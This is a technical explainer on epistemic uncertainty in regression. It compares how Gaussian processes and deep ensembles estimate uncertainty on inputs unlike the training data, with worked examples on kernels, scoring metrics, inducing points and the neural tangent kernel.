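# Model uncertainty in neural regression: how Gaussian processes, deep ensembles and MC dropout behave on inputs unlike the training data

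## What model uncertainty means in regression

Regression is the task of predicting a number from one or more inputs, such as the strength of concrete from its recipe and age. A regression model learns the relation from examples and then returns a prediction for any input, even one unlike all of the examples. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about the function the model has learned. More data or a better model could reduce it. It matters most where examples are sparse or absent. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) gives the example of a power plant that schedules its output for a heatwave hotter than any day in its operating record.

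Engineers and scientists commonly estimate model uncertainty in one of three ways. A Gaussian process puts a probability distribution directly on functions. A deep ensemble trains several neural networks separately on the same data, from different random starting weights, and uses their disagreement as the uncertainty estimate. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uses a single network and randomly switches off some of its units to produce varied predictions. These methods can give very different estimates for the same data and the same unfamiliar input because each is based on a different collection of possible functions.

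### Noise and model uncertainty

The usual starting point is the equation

y = f(x) + ε

where f is a fixed but unknown function and ε is noise, random scatter with an average of zero. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, take the noise to be Gaussian with a variance σ²(x) that may differ from one input to another. Someone who measures y many times at the same x gets many different values. Their average settles down to f(x), so uncertainty about the function shrinks there. The scatter of the next measurement does not shrink, however many came before it. This remaining part is aleatoric uncertainty, or simply noise.

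A standard identity, the law of total variance, separates the two. Let θ stand for one candidate model, for example one setting of a network's weights. The candidate predicts a mean μ_θ(x) and a noise variance σ_θ²(x), and each candidate has some probability. Then

Var(y | x) = average over θ of σ_θ²(x) + variance over θ of μ_θ(x)

The total variance is the average predicted noise variance plus the variance of the predicted means. If μ̄ is the average of the predicted means, the deviation y − μ̄ equals (y − μ_θ) + (μ_θ − μ̄). Squaring and averaging gives these two variances and a cross term, which vanishes because y − μ_θ averages to zero within each candidate. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, use this identity to define the noise part and the model part of a prediction's uncertainty.

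For M networks with equal weight the identity becomes a short sum:

Var(y | x) = (1/M) Σ σ_m²(x) + (1/M) Σ (μ_m(x) − μ̄(x))²

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, note that the total variance is exactly the average noise variance plus the variance of the means when the combined prediction is a mixture of the networks' Gaussian predictions. Suppose two networks predict means of 10 and 14 with noise variances of 1 and 3. The average noise variance is 2 and the variance of the means is 4, so the total is 6. The spread is the standard deviation of a method's possible predictions at one input. Here it is 2, the square root of the variance of the means.

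The spread measures only disagreement among the candidates. If every candidate makes the same error, the spread is zero. Jiménez and colleagues list such shared errors among five sources of model uncertainty, alongside limited data and randomness in training.

The boundary between noise and model uncertainty also depends on the model. The roll of a die is noise to anyone who records only the upper face, but Haußmann and colleagues point out that enough microscopic information would make it predictable. Radioactive decay stays random under standard quantum mechanics, however detailed the model. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore call the split a modelling convention, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that a two-way division is too coarse for the ways researchers use it and has caused confusion. The variance identity still holds, because it is arithmetic, but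 researchers disagree about what its two terms mean.

Describing model uncertainty as "reducible by more data" also needs a qualification. In regions without training data, more data reduces model uncertainty only if it is informative about those regions. Young (2026) gives a simple example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Someone tosses a fair coin once and hides the result, which is the label at x = 1. Every training example sits at x = 0, where each label is a new, independent coin toss. A million examples at x = 0 do not reduce the uncertainty about the label at x = 1, but a single observation at x = 1 removes it.

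### Networks, priors and posteriors

A neural network computes its output through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products and an offset, and passes the sum z through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The graph of a ReLU network with one input is therefore made of straight segments, and it continues as a straight line past the last bend. For example, two ReLU units can produce the V-shaped function |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

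Training by gradient descent starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that lower a loss, such as the average squared error on the data. Many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well, and training runs that start from different weights usually end at different settings. Networks with these settings make nearly the same predictions at the training inputs but may make different ones elsewhere.

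Bayesian statistics offers a way to keep all the settings that fit, each with a probability. The prior p(θ) is the distribution over weights before the data D come in. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability of the data under a given setting. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution after the data:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a posterior distribution over its weights θ instead of single values. Its prediction is an average over the posterior, and its spread is the standard deviation of the predicted means as θ varies over the posterior. A common prior makes every weight Gaussian around zero, which favours small weights. Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, show that training a network to minimise squared error plus a penalty on the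 squared weights leads to a peak of the corresponding posterior. A single peak has no spread, though, and the full posterior has no closed form for practical networks, because p(D) is an integral over every possible setting of the weights. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws weights from the posterior by simulating the motion of a particle, approaches the exact answer given enough samples, but it needs so much computation that researchers use it mainly as a reference for less demanding methods.

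### Four ways an input can be unlike the training data

An unfamiliar input may lie in a gap between regions with data, beyond the range of the data, in a region with only a few examples, or in a region where the function changes faster than the examples can show. The categories can overlap.

A gap has data on both sides. Grogan and colleagues illustrate this with a sine curve that has training points between x = 0 and x = 10 but few or none between 4 and 6. Every candidate function must pass close to the data at both edges, so the spread between the functions grows from each edge and peaks near the middle.

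When a model extrapolates beyond the range of the data, training points constrain the function on only one side. In the sine example, the spread keeps growing outside the interval from 0 to 10 until it is about as large as the range of the outputs. Lawal and colleagues built realistic cases from engineering data. They trained models on concrete up to 28 days old and tested them on older concrete. They also trained models on ship speeds up to 21 knots and tested them at 24 to 27 knots. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) describes a cleaner test, which compares two training sets of equal size. One covers the input space evenly, while the other has no points in the outermost shell, where about a fifth of the test points lie. Model uncertainty should rise in the empty shell. The noise is a fixed function of x, so its estimate should not change,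 and a method that raises its noise estimate there has confused model uncertainty with noise.

Model uncertainty can be high where training data is sparse but not absent. In *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (2026), a network trained to predict Californian house prices had higher model uncertainty in areas with few districts and in areas with only poor districts, which were rare in the training data. There is no sharp line between a sparsely sampled region and a gap. In a noisy version of the coin construction, Young lets a small share η of the examples fall at x = 1 and proves that the number of examples needed to learn much about that point grows as 1/η. If one example in ten thousand falls in a region, a dataset of a thousand examples will usually have a gap there.

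The fourth case depends more on the function than on where the inputs lie. Jiménez and colleagues use sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) for x between 0 and 1, which goes through more than seven full oscillations before x = 0.4 and then declines smoothly. Distance to the nearest training input does not predict the error here, because a test input on the left may have training inputs close by on both sides and still fall on a peak that contains none of them.

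All four cases assume that f itself stays the same, but it may change. Lawal and colleagues, for example, also tested models of jet-engine wear on engines with a fault absent from the training data. The sensor readings from these engines overlapped widely with those from the training engines. Such inputs can look just like the training data, in which case a method that judges novelty from x alone cannot detect that f has changed.

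### Two observations and two queries

A two-point dataset is small enough to work through by hand. The observations are y = 1 at x = −1 and x = +1, without noise. The queries are x = 0, between the observations, and x = 3, two units beyond the last one. Because there is no noise, the total variance at each query is all model uncertainty.

Infinitely many functions pass through both points, and the spread depends on which of them count as possible. Take three candidates with equal probability: the constant 1, the parabola x², and its mirror image 2 − x². All three equal 1 at both observations. At x = 0 they give 1, 0 and 2, with a spread of 0.82. At x = 3 they give 1, 9 and −7, with a spread of 6.53. Other sets of candidates fit just as well:

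| Candidates | Spread at x = 0 (gap) | Spread at x = 3 (extrapolation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, x², 2 − x² | 0.82 | 6.53 |
| 1, \|x\|, 2 − \|x\| | 0.82 | 1.63 |
| 1, −cos(πx), 2 + cos(πx) | 1.63 | 0 |

Replacing the parabolas with V-shapes, which a ReLU network can represent exactly, leaves the spread in the gap unchanged but cuts the spread at x = 3 to a quarter. With the periodic candidates, the order reverses and the query at x = 3 becomes the certain one. The two observations do not determine which of these rows to use, so in every method for model uncertainty the choice comes from something else, either an explicit prior or the way a network happens to train.

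### How to score uncertainty

Testers cannot observe the correct spread in a real application, but they can compare predictions with outcomes, usually using prediction intervals. For a Gaussian prediction with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the 95% interval runs from μ − 1.96σ to μ + 1.96σ, where σ² is the total variance, including noise.

Coverage is the share of true outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals, and for 95% intervals it should be close to 0.95. A method can reach full coverage with intervals too wide to be useful, so testers also report the average interval width. Because coverage is averaged over inputs, it can hide poor results in one region. A method that covers all 90 familiar test points but only 5 of 10 points in a gap in the training data still has a coverage of 0.95.

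The negative log-likelihood (NLL) combines accuracy and width in one number. For a Gaussian prediction it is

NLL = ½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

averaged over the test points, and lower is better. The logarithm grows with σ and so penalises needless width. The fraction penalises errors that are large relative to σ, and since the error is squared, a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. For a given error the NLL is lowest when σ equals the size of that error. Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*, trained a deep ensemble of five networks on a cosine curve with no data between x = 0.35 and x = 0.65, and then tested it across the whole range. The true distribution had an NLL of −1.6 on the test set. The ensemble's was 36.4.

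Rank correlation tests only whether larger errors come with larger predicted uncertainties. The tester ranks the test points by predicted uncertainty and again by absolute error, then computes the correlation between the two rankings (Spearman's coefficient). A value of 1 means identical order, and 0 means no relation. As *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) points out, the coefficient stays the same under any transformation of the uncertainties that preserves their order, so it doesn't measure their size.

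Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues advise against using rank correlation at all. On data with equal noise everywhere, even the true distribution scored 0.008, as expected, because the correct uncertainty is the same at every point and there is nothing to rank. They also report 0.028 for the true distribution on data where the noise varies with x, which is odd because larger errors should occur where the noise is larger. A sounder conclusion is that a low value has several possible causes, and that the coefficient is most useful where the correct uncertainty varies widely, as it does between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

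A high value can mislead as well. Take five test points with absolute errors of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and three methods that make the same predictions but attach different standard deviations to them:

| Method | σ at the five points | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average width | Average NLL | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0 | 1.2 | 49.6 | 1 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 11.8 | 2.4 | 1 |
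| C | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1 | 11.8 | 2.6 | undefined |

Method A's standard deviations rank the errors perfectly, but every outcome lies ten standard deviations from its prediction. An engineer could use A to decide which predictions to check first but could not rely on any of its intervals. Multiplying A's standard deviations by ten gives B, which has the same rank correlation and full coverage. B and C have the same coverage and average width, and only the NLL and the rank correlation show that B's intervals are wider where the errors are larger.

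Deep ensembles can show a milder form of A's fault. Lawal and colleagues tested them on seven engineering datasets under conditions absent or nearly absent from training. The rank correlation between interval width and error had a median of 0.65, but the 95% intervals covered only 60% of outcomes on average. Multiplying the widths by a suitable factor could widen the intervals without changing their ranking. Choosing that factor requires known errors from the new conditions, and Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a factor fitted to the old conditions would work under the new ones.

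## Gaussian processes: uncertainty set by the kernel

A Gaussian process (GP) is a prior over functions that the modeller specifies before using the data. By definition, the function values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A mean function, usually set to zero, and a kernel specify the process completely. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between f(x) and f(x′). Geostatisticians call the method kriging, a term that *Gaussian Process Regression* traces to work from 1963. The standard machine-learning account is *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006).

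A common kernel is the squared exponential, also known as the Gaussian or RBF kernel:

k(x, x′) = σ_f² exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

The signal variance σ_f² is the prior variance of f at every input. The length scale ℓ determines how far apart inputs can be before their outputs become nearly unrelated. The correlation between two outputs is 0.61 when the inputs are one length scale apart, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three.

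### From prior to posterior

In their chapter *Regression*, Rasmussen and Williams suggest picturing the posterior as the functions left after sampling from the prior and rejecting those that miss the data. For a GP, a short calculation gives the same posterior without sampling.

Let **f** be the vector of function values at the n training inputs and f* the unknown value at a new input x*. The matrix K holds the kernel values for all pairs of training inputs. The vector k* holds those between x* and each training input, and k** = k(x*, x*) is the prior variance at x*. Now split f* into a part that depends on **f** and a remainder r:

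f* = k*ᵀK⁻¹**f** + r

The covariance between r and **f** is k*ᵀ − k*ᵀK⁻¹K = 0. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so observing **f** reveals nothing about r. If the observations y are free of noise, **f** equals y, and all remaining uncertainty about f* comes from r. This gives the posterior mean and variance:

μ(x*) = k*ᵀK⁻¹y

V(x*) = k** − k*ᵀK⁻¹k*

The mean is a weighted sum of the observed outputs. The variance is the prior variance k** minus a second term, which is the reduction in uncertainty about f* due to the observations. This term is large when x* has high covariance with the training inputs and close to zero when it has almost none. The inverse matrix K⁻¹ accounts for overlap between observations, because two neighbouring observations provide less information than two independent ones.

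If the observations contain noise with variance σ_n², K becomes K + σ_n²I in both formulas, where I is the identity matrix. The spread is then √V(x*), and the total variance for a new measurement is V(x*) + σ_n².

The outputs y appear in the mean but not in the variance, so for fixed kernel settings the variance depends only on where the training inputs lie. Changing two training outputs from 1 and 1 to 1 and −50 would change the prediction between those two points but not its standard deviation. Pramanick and Karvonen (2026) point out in *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions* that the variance can be a poor guide to the true error if the GP is a poor model of f.

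### The two-point example

The running example has outputs of 1 at x = −1 and x = +1, without noise. Take a squared exponential kernel with σ_f² = 1 and ℓ = 1. The covariance between the two observed values is e⁻² = 0.135. At x = 0, the covariance with each observation is e^(−1/2) = 0.607, so

V(0) = 1 − 2 × 0.607² / (1 + 0.135) = 0.352

and the spread is 0.59. Either observation alone would remove 0.368 of the prior variance. Together they remove 0.648, which is less than twice as much because they partly repeat each other. At x = 3, the covariances are 0.135 with the nearer observation and 0.0003 with the farther one. They remove only 0.019 of the variance, which leaves a spread of 0.99.

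Other length scales give very different results:

| Length scale ℓ | Mean at x = 0 | Spread at x = 0 | Mean at x = 3 | Spread at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.07 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.007 | 0.96 | 0.05 |

All four models fit the data exactly. Increasing ℓ from 1 to 3 divides the spread in the gap by more than seven and the spread at x = 3 by about two. With ℓ = 0.3, the prediction in the middle of the gap is as uncertain as it would be with no data. For the same two observations, the uncertainty in the gap can therefore range from almost none to its no-data level, depending on ℓ, which the modeller has to supply or estimate.

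The form of the kernel matters as much as its length scale. The Matérn family has an extra setting, ν, that controls smoothness, and the squared exponential is its limit as ν goes to infinity. At ν = ½ the kernel is σ_f² exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ), and the functions are continuous but jagged. A jagged function can change more over a short distance than a smooth one, so with ℓ = 3 this kernel gives spreads of 0.57 at x = 0 and 0.86 at x = 3, compared with 0.08 and 0.46 for the squared exponential.

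The same effect appears in applications. *ALABI* (2026) compares two GP approximations of a computationally demanding function of four parameters. With length scales of about 1.6 to 3, the predictions were smooth and the uncertainty bands narrow. When the permitted range forced the length scales below 0.01, functions drawn from the posterior oscillated rapidly, the bands were much wider, and the mean deviated from the true function.

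### Fitting the kernel settings

Modellers usually estimate the kernel settings from the training data by maximising the marginal likelihood. This is the probability density of the observed outputs under the prior, averaged over all functions. With K_y = K + σ_n²I, its logarithm is

log p(y) = −½ yᵀK_y⁻¹y − ½ log det K_y − (n/2) log 2π

*GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters* (Rasmussen, 2022) describes the first term as a measure of fit and the second as a penalty for complexity. A very short length scale can fit almost any data, but it spreads the prior probability over so many possible datasets that the observed one has low density.

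Two identities that Pramanick and Karvonen give for noise-free data offer another way to read the formula. If the training points are put in any order and each is predicted from those before it, the negative log marginal likelihood is exactly the sum of the negative log-likelihoods of these predictions. Maximising the marginal likelihood therefore selects the settings under which the training points best predict one another. The sum doesn't test predictions at inputs where there are no data.

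In the two-point example, the GP predicts the first output as 0 with a standard deviation of 1, whatever the length scale. With ℓ = 1, it then predicts the second as 0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.99. With ℓ = 3, it predicts 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.60, so the prediction is closer to the observed 1 and less uncertain. The log marginal likelihood rises from −2.71 to −1.88, and reaches −0.72 at ℓ = 10. As ℓ grows further, the likelihood rises without limit and the spread shrinks to zero everywhere. Fitting ℓ to just two equal outputs therefore gives a constant function with no predicted uncertainty. If the outputs were 1 and −1 instead, every increase in ℓ would lower the marginal likelihood, and the fit would end at the shortest length scale the modeller allowed. The observed outputs therefore influence the spread, but only through a few settings that apply to the whole input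 space.

In *Regression*, Rasmussen and Williams generated noisy data from a GP with length scale ℓ = 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, then fitted the noise with ℓ fixed at other values. At ℓ = 0.3, the fitted noise fell to 0.00005, because a quickly varying function could pass through almost every point. At ℓ = 3, it rose to 0.89, because a slowly varying function could not follow the data. The length scale therefore also determines how much of its uncertainty the model attributes to noise and how much to not knowing the function. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the original settings, and more data make such extreme fits less likely.

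Even with plenty of data, the fitted length scale may not settle. Pramanick and Karvonen study a fixed function on the interval from −1 to 1, observed without noise and modelled with a squared exponential kernel. They prove that if the function contains no frequencies above some limit, the fitted length scale grows without bound, at least in proportion to √(log n), where n is the number of observations. This growth can be very slow, since √(log n) increases by a factor of only 2.4 between ten and a million observations. The length scale can also shrink too far. In *Instrumental and Proximal Causal Inference with Gaussian Processes* (2026), the optimised length scale of one variable fell almost to zero, which made the estimated function too rough and spoiled both the predictions and the uncertainty estimates. The paper proposes setting that length scale by a simple rule instead of optimising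 it.

### When one region says little about another

Pramanick and Karvonen's theorem holds even if all the observations lie in one small part of the interval, because functions drawn from a GP with a squared exponential kernel are analytic, and the values of an analytic function on any short stretch determine it everywhere. Under this prior, enough exact data from one region would remove all uncertainty about every other region. Real functions rarely justify so strong an assumption. For example, a material's strength may change smoothly as it cools until it reaches a temperature at which it turns brittle, and measurements above that temperature may not reveal the change.

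The squared exponential and Matérn kernels are both stationary, so the covariance depends only on the difference between two inputs, not on where they lie, and the length scale is the same everywhere. James and Guinness (2025), in *A Framework for Nonstationary Gaussian Processes with Neural Network Parameters*, observe that modellers often assume stationarity without considering whether it suits their data.

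To extend the two-point example, suppose a function behaves as if ℓ = 1 on the left of its range and ℓ = 10 on the right, and each side has a gap two units wide with an output of 1 at both ends. The correct spreads in the middle of the gaps are 0.59 on the left and 0.007 on the right. A single compromise of ℓ = 3 gives 0.08 in both. On the left, the 95% interval then contains the true value only about 20% of the time, while on the right it almost always contains it but is eleven times too wide. A region with more observations contributes more terms to the marginal likelihood, so the compromise will usually be closer to that region's length scale. If the smooth side has most of the data, the GP will be overconfident on the rough side, where there are fewer observations to reveal the problem.

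A non-stationary kernel lets the settings vary with the input. For a single input variable, the Gibbs kernel with unit variance is

k(x, x′) = √(2ℓ(x)ℓ(x′) / (ℓ(x)² + ℓ(x′)²)) × exp(−(x − x′)² / (ℓ(x)² + ℓ(x′)²))

where ℓ(x) is now a function. If ℓ(x) is constant, this becomes the squared exponential. At x = x′ the kernel equals 1 everywhere, so a varying length scale changes how quickly the spread grows away from the data but not the maximum it can reach. To vary the maximum, a modeller can multiply a stationary kernel by σ(x)σ(x′), as *Kriging via variably scaled kernels* (2026) describes. Other methods stretch and compress the input axis before applying a stationary kernel, or fit a separate GP to each region.

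With a non-stationary kernel, uncertainty can be higher where the function changes sharply as well as where data are sparse. *gp2Scale* (2025) applies such a kernel to elevation data for the United States. The posterior standard deviation is higher in the interior, where data are sparse, and near sharp changes in the terrain, where the kernel gives neighbouring points a lower correlation.

But ℓ(x) is itself an unknown function, and the data constrain it least where the spread matters most. *Bayesian Inference of Expensive Simulators* (2026) describes a model that represents the length scales with further GPs. In a wide gap these GPs return to their own priors, so the modeller's assumptions about ℓ(x) again determine the spread. James and Guinness instead use a neural network to calculate the varying settings. Their version with varying signal variance and noise had a lower squared error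 than a stationary GP on most of twelve benchmark datasets, but the test points came from random splits of the same data. Far from the training inputs, such a model's spread depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

### Averaging over kernel settings

Using a single best estimate of the kernel settings ignores uncertainty about those settings. Lalchand, Burt and colleagues (2022) warn in *Sparse Gaussian Process Hyperparameters* that this can severely bias the estimates and make predictions overconfident. The Bayesian remedy is to place a prior on the settings and average the predictions over their posterior. *The cosmic tetrarchy* (2026), which uses GPs to reconstruct cosmological functions, calculates the resulting variance by the law of total variance, with the kernel settings as θ.

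In the two-point example, suppose that ℓ = 1 and ℓ = 3 are equally likely before the data come in. The marginal likelihood of ℓ = 3 is 2.3 times higher, so the posterior probabilities are 0.30 and 0.70. Then

| | Average GP variance | Variance of the means | Combined spread | Spread with ℓ = 3 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.111 | 0.0001 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| x = 3 | 0.445 | 0.065 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

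Averaging the two models makes the spread in the gap about four times as large as the better-fitting length scale gives alone. Almost all of the increase comes from the chance that the function varies quickly, since the two models predict nearly the same mean there. At x = 3, the difference between their predicted means, 0.12 and 0.67, also adds to the spread.

The effect is usually smaller when the data constrain the settings well. In *Gaussian Process Reconstruction of Cosmological Parameters with Gravitational Wave Sirens* (2026), averaging widened the intervals by about 10 to 30%. According to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026), averaging should improve calibration most when there are few data points or many input variables.

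The prior on the settings also has the most influence when there are few data points. With two equal outputs, the marginal likelihood grows in proportion to ℓ when ℓ is large, so the average over ℓ exists only if the prior on ℓ falls off faster than about 1/ℓ². *Influence of Prior Distributions on Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Inference* (2025) notes that modellers often lack the information to choose this prior. Averaging over ℓ also cannot correct a kernel of the wrong form, because every model in the average still has a single length scale for the whole input space.

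Modellers can also correct the intervals after fitting the GP. One method in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) keeps the posterior mean but fits a new predictive distribution to the GP's errors, each divided by its predicted standard deviation. Those errors can be computed only where there are data, so the correction may not hold elsewhere.

### Far from the data

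As x* moves away from all the training inputs, a squared exponential or Matérn kernel makes every entry of k* approach zero. The posterior mean then returns to the prior mean and the posterior variance to the prior variance. With one noise-free observation at distance d and a squared exponential kernel, the spread is

σ_f √(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²))

which is 0.80 σ_f at one length scale and 0.99 σ_f at two. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, use this kernel as their example of uncertainty that does identify unfamiliar inputs, in contrast to kernels derived from common neural networks.

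A Gaussian process's uncertainty is high far from the data, but it can still be too low. The standard deviation never exceeds σ_f, so it is the same at x = 300 as at x = 5. In the example with ℓ = 1, the 95% interval at x = 3 runs from −1.8 to 2.1. If the true function is x², which also passes through both observations, its value there is 9, about nine standard deviations from the prediction. Fitting σ_f to the data helps only if the outputs near the training inputs vary about as much as those farther away.

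The mean can also be misleading. With ℓ = 1 it falls from 1 at the last observation to 0.12 at x = 3, although the data show no downward trend, because it returns to the prior mean of zero. Subtracting the average of the training outputs, or a fitted trend, gives the mean a more sensible value to return to.

Other kernels extrapolate differently. Adding a linear kernel, proportional to xx′, allows for an unknown slope, so the spread keeps growing with distance. A periodic kernel with a period of 2 forces f(3) to equal f(1), so the spread at x = 3 is zero, as it was for the periodic candidates in the two-point table. A GP therefore gives high uncertainty far from its data only if its kernel makes distant outputs nearly unrelated.

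### Large datasets and inducing points

Exact GP prediction requires factorising the n × n matrix K_y. The time for this grows as n³ and the memory as n², so twice as many observations take eight times as long. For 100,000 observations, the matrix alone fills 80 gigabytes in double precision. Fitting the kernel settings multiplies the time, because each optimisation step needs a new factorisation.

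One way to reduce the computation is to use a kernel that is exactly zero for inputs more than a certain distance apart. Most of the covariance matrix is then zeros, which the computer need not store. *gp2Scale* combines such kernels with distributed computing to run exact GPs on 10 million data points.

A more common approach summarises the data by the function's values at M inducing points, with M much smaller than n. These values, u, receive their own Gaussian distribution with mean m and covariance S, which the modeller fits so that the approximation comes as close as possible to the exact posterior. The time then grows as nM². With 80,000 observations and 1,000 inducing points, this is 6,400 times less than n³. *Uncertainty-Aware Flow Field Reconstruction Using SVGP Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) gives the predictive variance, which can be rearranged as

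V(x*) = [k** − k*ᵀK_Z⁻¹k*] + k*ᵀK_Z⁻¹SK_Z⁻¹k*

Here K_Z holds the kernel values between inducing points, and k* holds those between x* and the inducing points. The bracket is the variance that would remain if the values at the inducing points were known exactly. The last term adds the uncertainty about those values. The training inputs affect the predictive variance only through S and the placement of the inducing points.

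With too few inducing points, the spread can be wrong in both directions. Take the two-point example with ℓ = 1, add noise with a variance of 0.1, and use a single inducing point at x = 0. With the best-fitting S, the spreads are:

| | Exact GP | One inducing point at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 (no observation) | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| x = 1 (observation) | 0.30 | 0.82 |

The approximate GP is most certain in the middle of the gap, where there are no data, and much less certain at an input that has an observation. An engineer who used its uncertainty to find unfamiliar inputs would wrongly judge the middle of the gap familiar and the observed input unfamiliar.

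The cause is a standard simplification. Once the values at the inducing points are given, the approximation assumes that the data provide no further information about the rest of the function. *New Bounds for Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes* (2025) notes that this is harmless when the inducing points capture all the relevant information. When they do not, the model underfits and tends to overestimate the noise variance, because detail it failed to learn is counted as noise. Bui, Ashman and Turner (2025), in *Tighter sparse variational Gaussian processes*, relax the simplification and allow smaller variances at the training points. Their version matched or outperformed the standard one with the same amount of computation.

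More inducing points bring the approximation closer to the exact posterior, but the number needed depends on the problem. For a related method that processes observations one at a time, *Fast rates in Bayesian online learning with approximate posteriors* (2026) proves an accuracy guarantee when the number of inducing variables grows as T^(d/(d+2s)), where T is the number of observations, d the number of inputs and s a measure of smoothness. With a million observations and s = 2, this is about 16 inducing variables for one input and 19,000 for ten, ignoring constant factors.

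## Deep ensembles: uncertainty from disagreement between trained networks

With a Gaussian process, the modeller specifies in advance which functions are plausible. In a deep ensemble, the networks' architecture, random starting weights and gradient descent determine this instead. Researchers had long averaged networks to improve accuracy. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) used the disagreement between the networks to estimate uncertainty.

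### The algorithm

For an input x, each network m outputs a mean μ_m(x) and a noise variance σ_m²(x). Training minimizes the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, averaged over the training examples, which pushes the variance output towards the typical squared error at each input.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw separate random starting weights for M networks. The recommended default is M = 5.
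2. Train every network on the whole dataset, each with the examples in its own random order.
3. At a query x, compute all M means and variances.
4. Combine the predictions as an equal mixture of M Gaussians, and compute its total variance from the identity for M networks.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace the mixture with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance to obtain intervals. They tried training each network on a different random sample of the data, a standard technique with decision trees, but this made the results worse. A sample of n examples drawn with replacement from a dataset of n contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so each network learns from less data. When every network trains on the full dataset instead, the starting weights and the order of the examples are the only sources of disagreement.

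A deep ensemble does not compare the query with the training inputs. The loss forces the networks to agree where there are data, but it has no term that makes them disagree elsewhere. It also constrains the variance output only at the training inputs, so the predicted variance in a gap between them is an extrapolation.

In the original tests on ten regression datasets, ensembles of five networks had a lower average NLL than MC dropout on eight and a higher average squared error on eight. The test points came from random splits of the same data, so these results provide little evidence about how either method behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

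### What training leaves of the starting function

For very wide networks it is possible to calculate the disagreement exactly. Let g(x) be the gradient of the network's output at x with respect to its weights. A small change Δθ in the weights changes the output by g(x)·Δθ. A gradient step on the squared error at a training input x′, where the network's error is e, changes the weights by −ηe g(x′), with η the step size. The output at x therefore changes by

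−ηe g(x)·g(x′)

The product Θ(x, x′) = g(x)·g(x′) is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. It describes how training at one input changes the output at another. For the one-weight model f(x) = wx, the gradient is x and the NTK is xx′, so a training step that raises the output at x = 1 by 0.1 raises it at x = 3 by 0.3.

In an ordinary network, the gradients and the NTK change as the weights change. As the hidden layers get wider, each weight changes less in fitting the data. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that in the limit of infinite width, the network behaves as a linear function of its weights throughout training. The NTK then stays constant during training and is the same for every random start.

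Let X be the training inputs, y the observed outputs and f₀ the function that the network computes before training. Once training has removed all error at the data, the network computes

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

This is the starting function plus a correction. The correction takes the errors of the starting function at the training inputs and carries them to x according to the NTK. Writing a(x) for the coefficients Θ(X, X)⁻¹Θ(X, x) gives

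f(x) = a(x)ᵀy + [f₀(x) − a(x)ᵀf₀(X)]

Every network in the ensemble shares the first term. The bracketed term differs between networks and is the part of the starting function that remains after training. It is zero at the training inputs and almost equal to the whole starting function where Θ(x, X) is close to zero.

The output of a wide network before training is a sum of many small random contributions, so by the central limit theorem the starting functions follow a Gaussian process. Call its kernel κ, the starting kernel. The variance of the bracket, which is the squared spread of an infinitely large ensemble, is

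V(x) = κ(x, x) − 2a(x)ᵀκ(X, x) + a(x)ᵀκ(X, X)a(x)

If the starting kernel is proportional to the NTK, so that κ = s²Θ, the last two terms combine and leave

V(x) = s² [Θ(x, x) − Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹Θ(X, x)]

which is the GP posterior variance for noise-free data with s²Θ as the prior kernel. Otherwise the formula mixes two kernels and is not the posterior variance of any GP. Lee and colleagues name only one kind of network that might be an exception, one with no nonlinear function and no offsets, which can represent only linear functions of its inputs.

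*A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2026) describes a single trained network as the posterior mean of a GP whose kernel is the NTK and whose prior mean is the network's function at initialization. A deep ensemble is therefore a set of posterior means from GPs with different random prior means. It does not use the posterior variances of those GPs.

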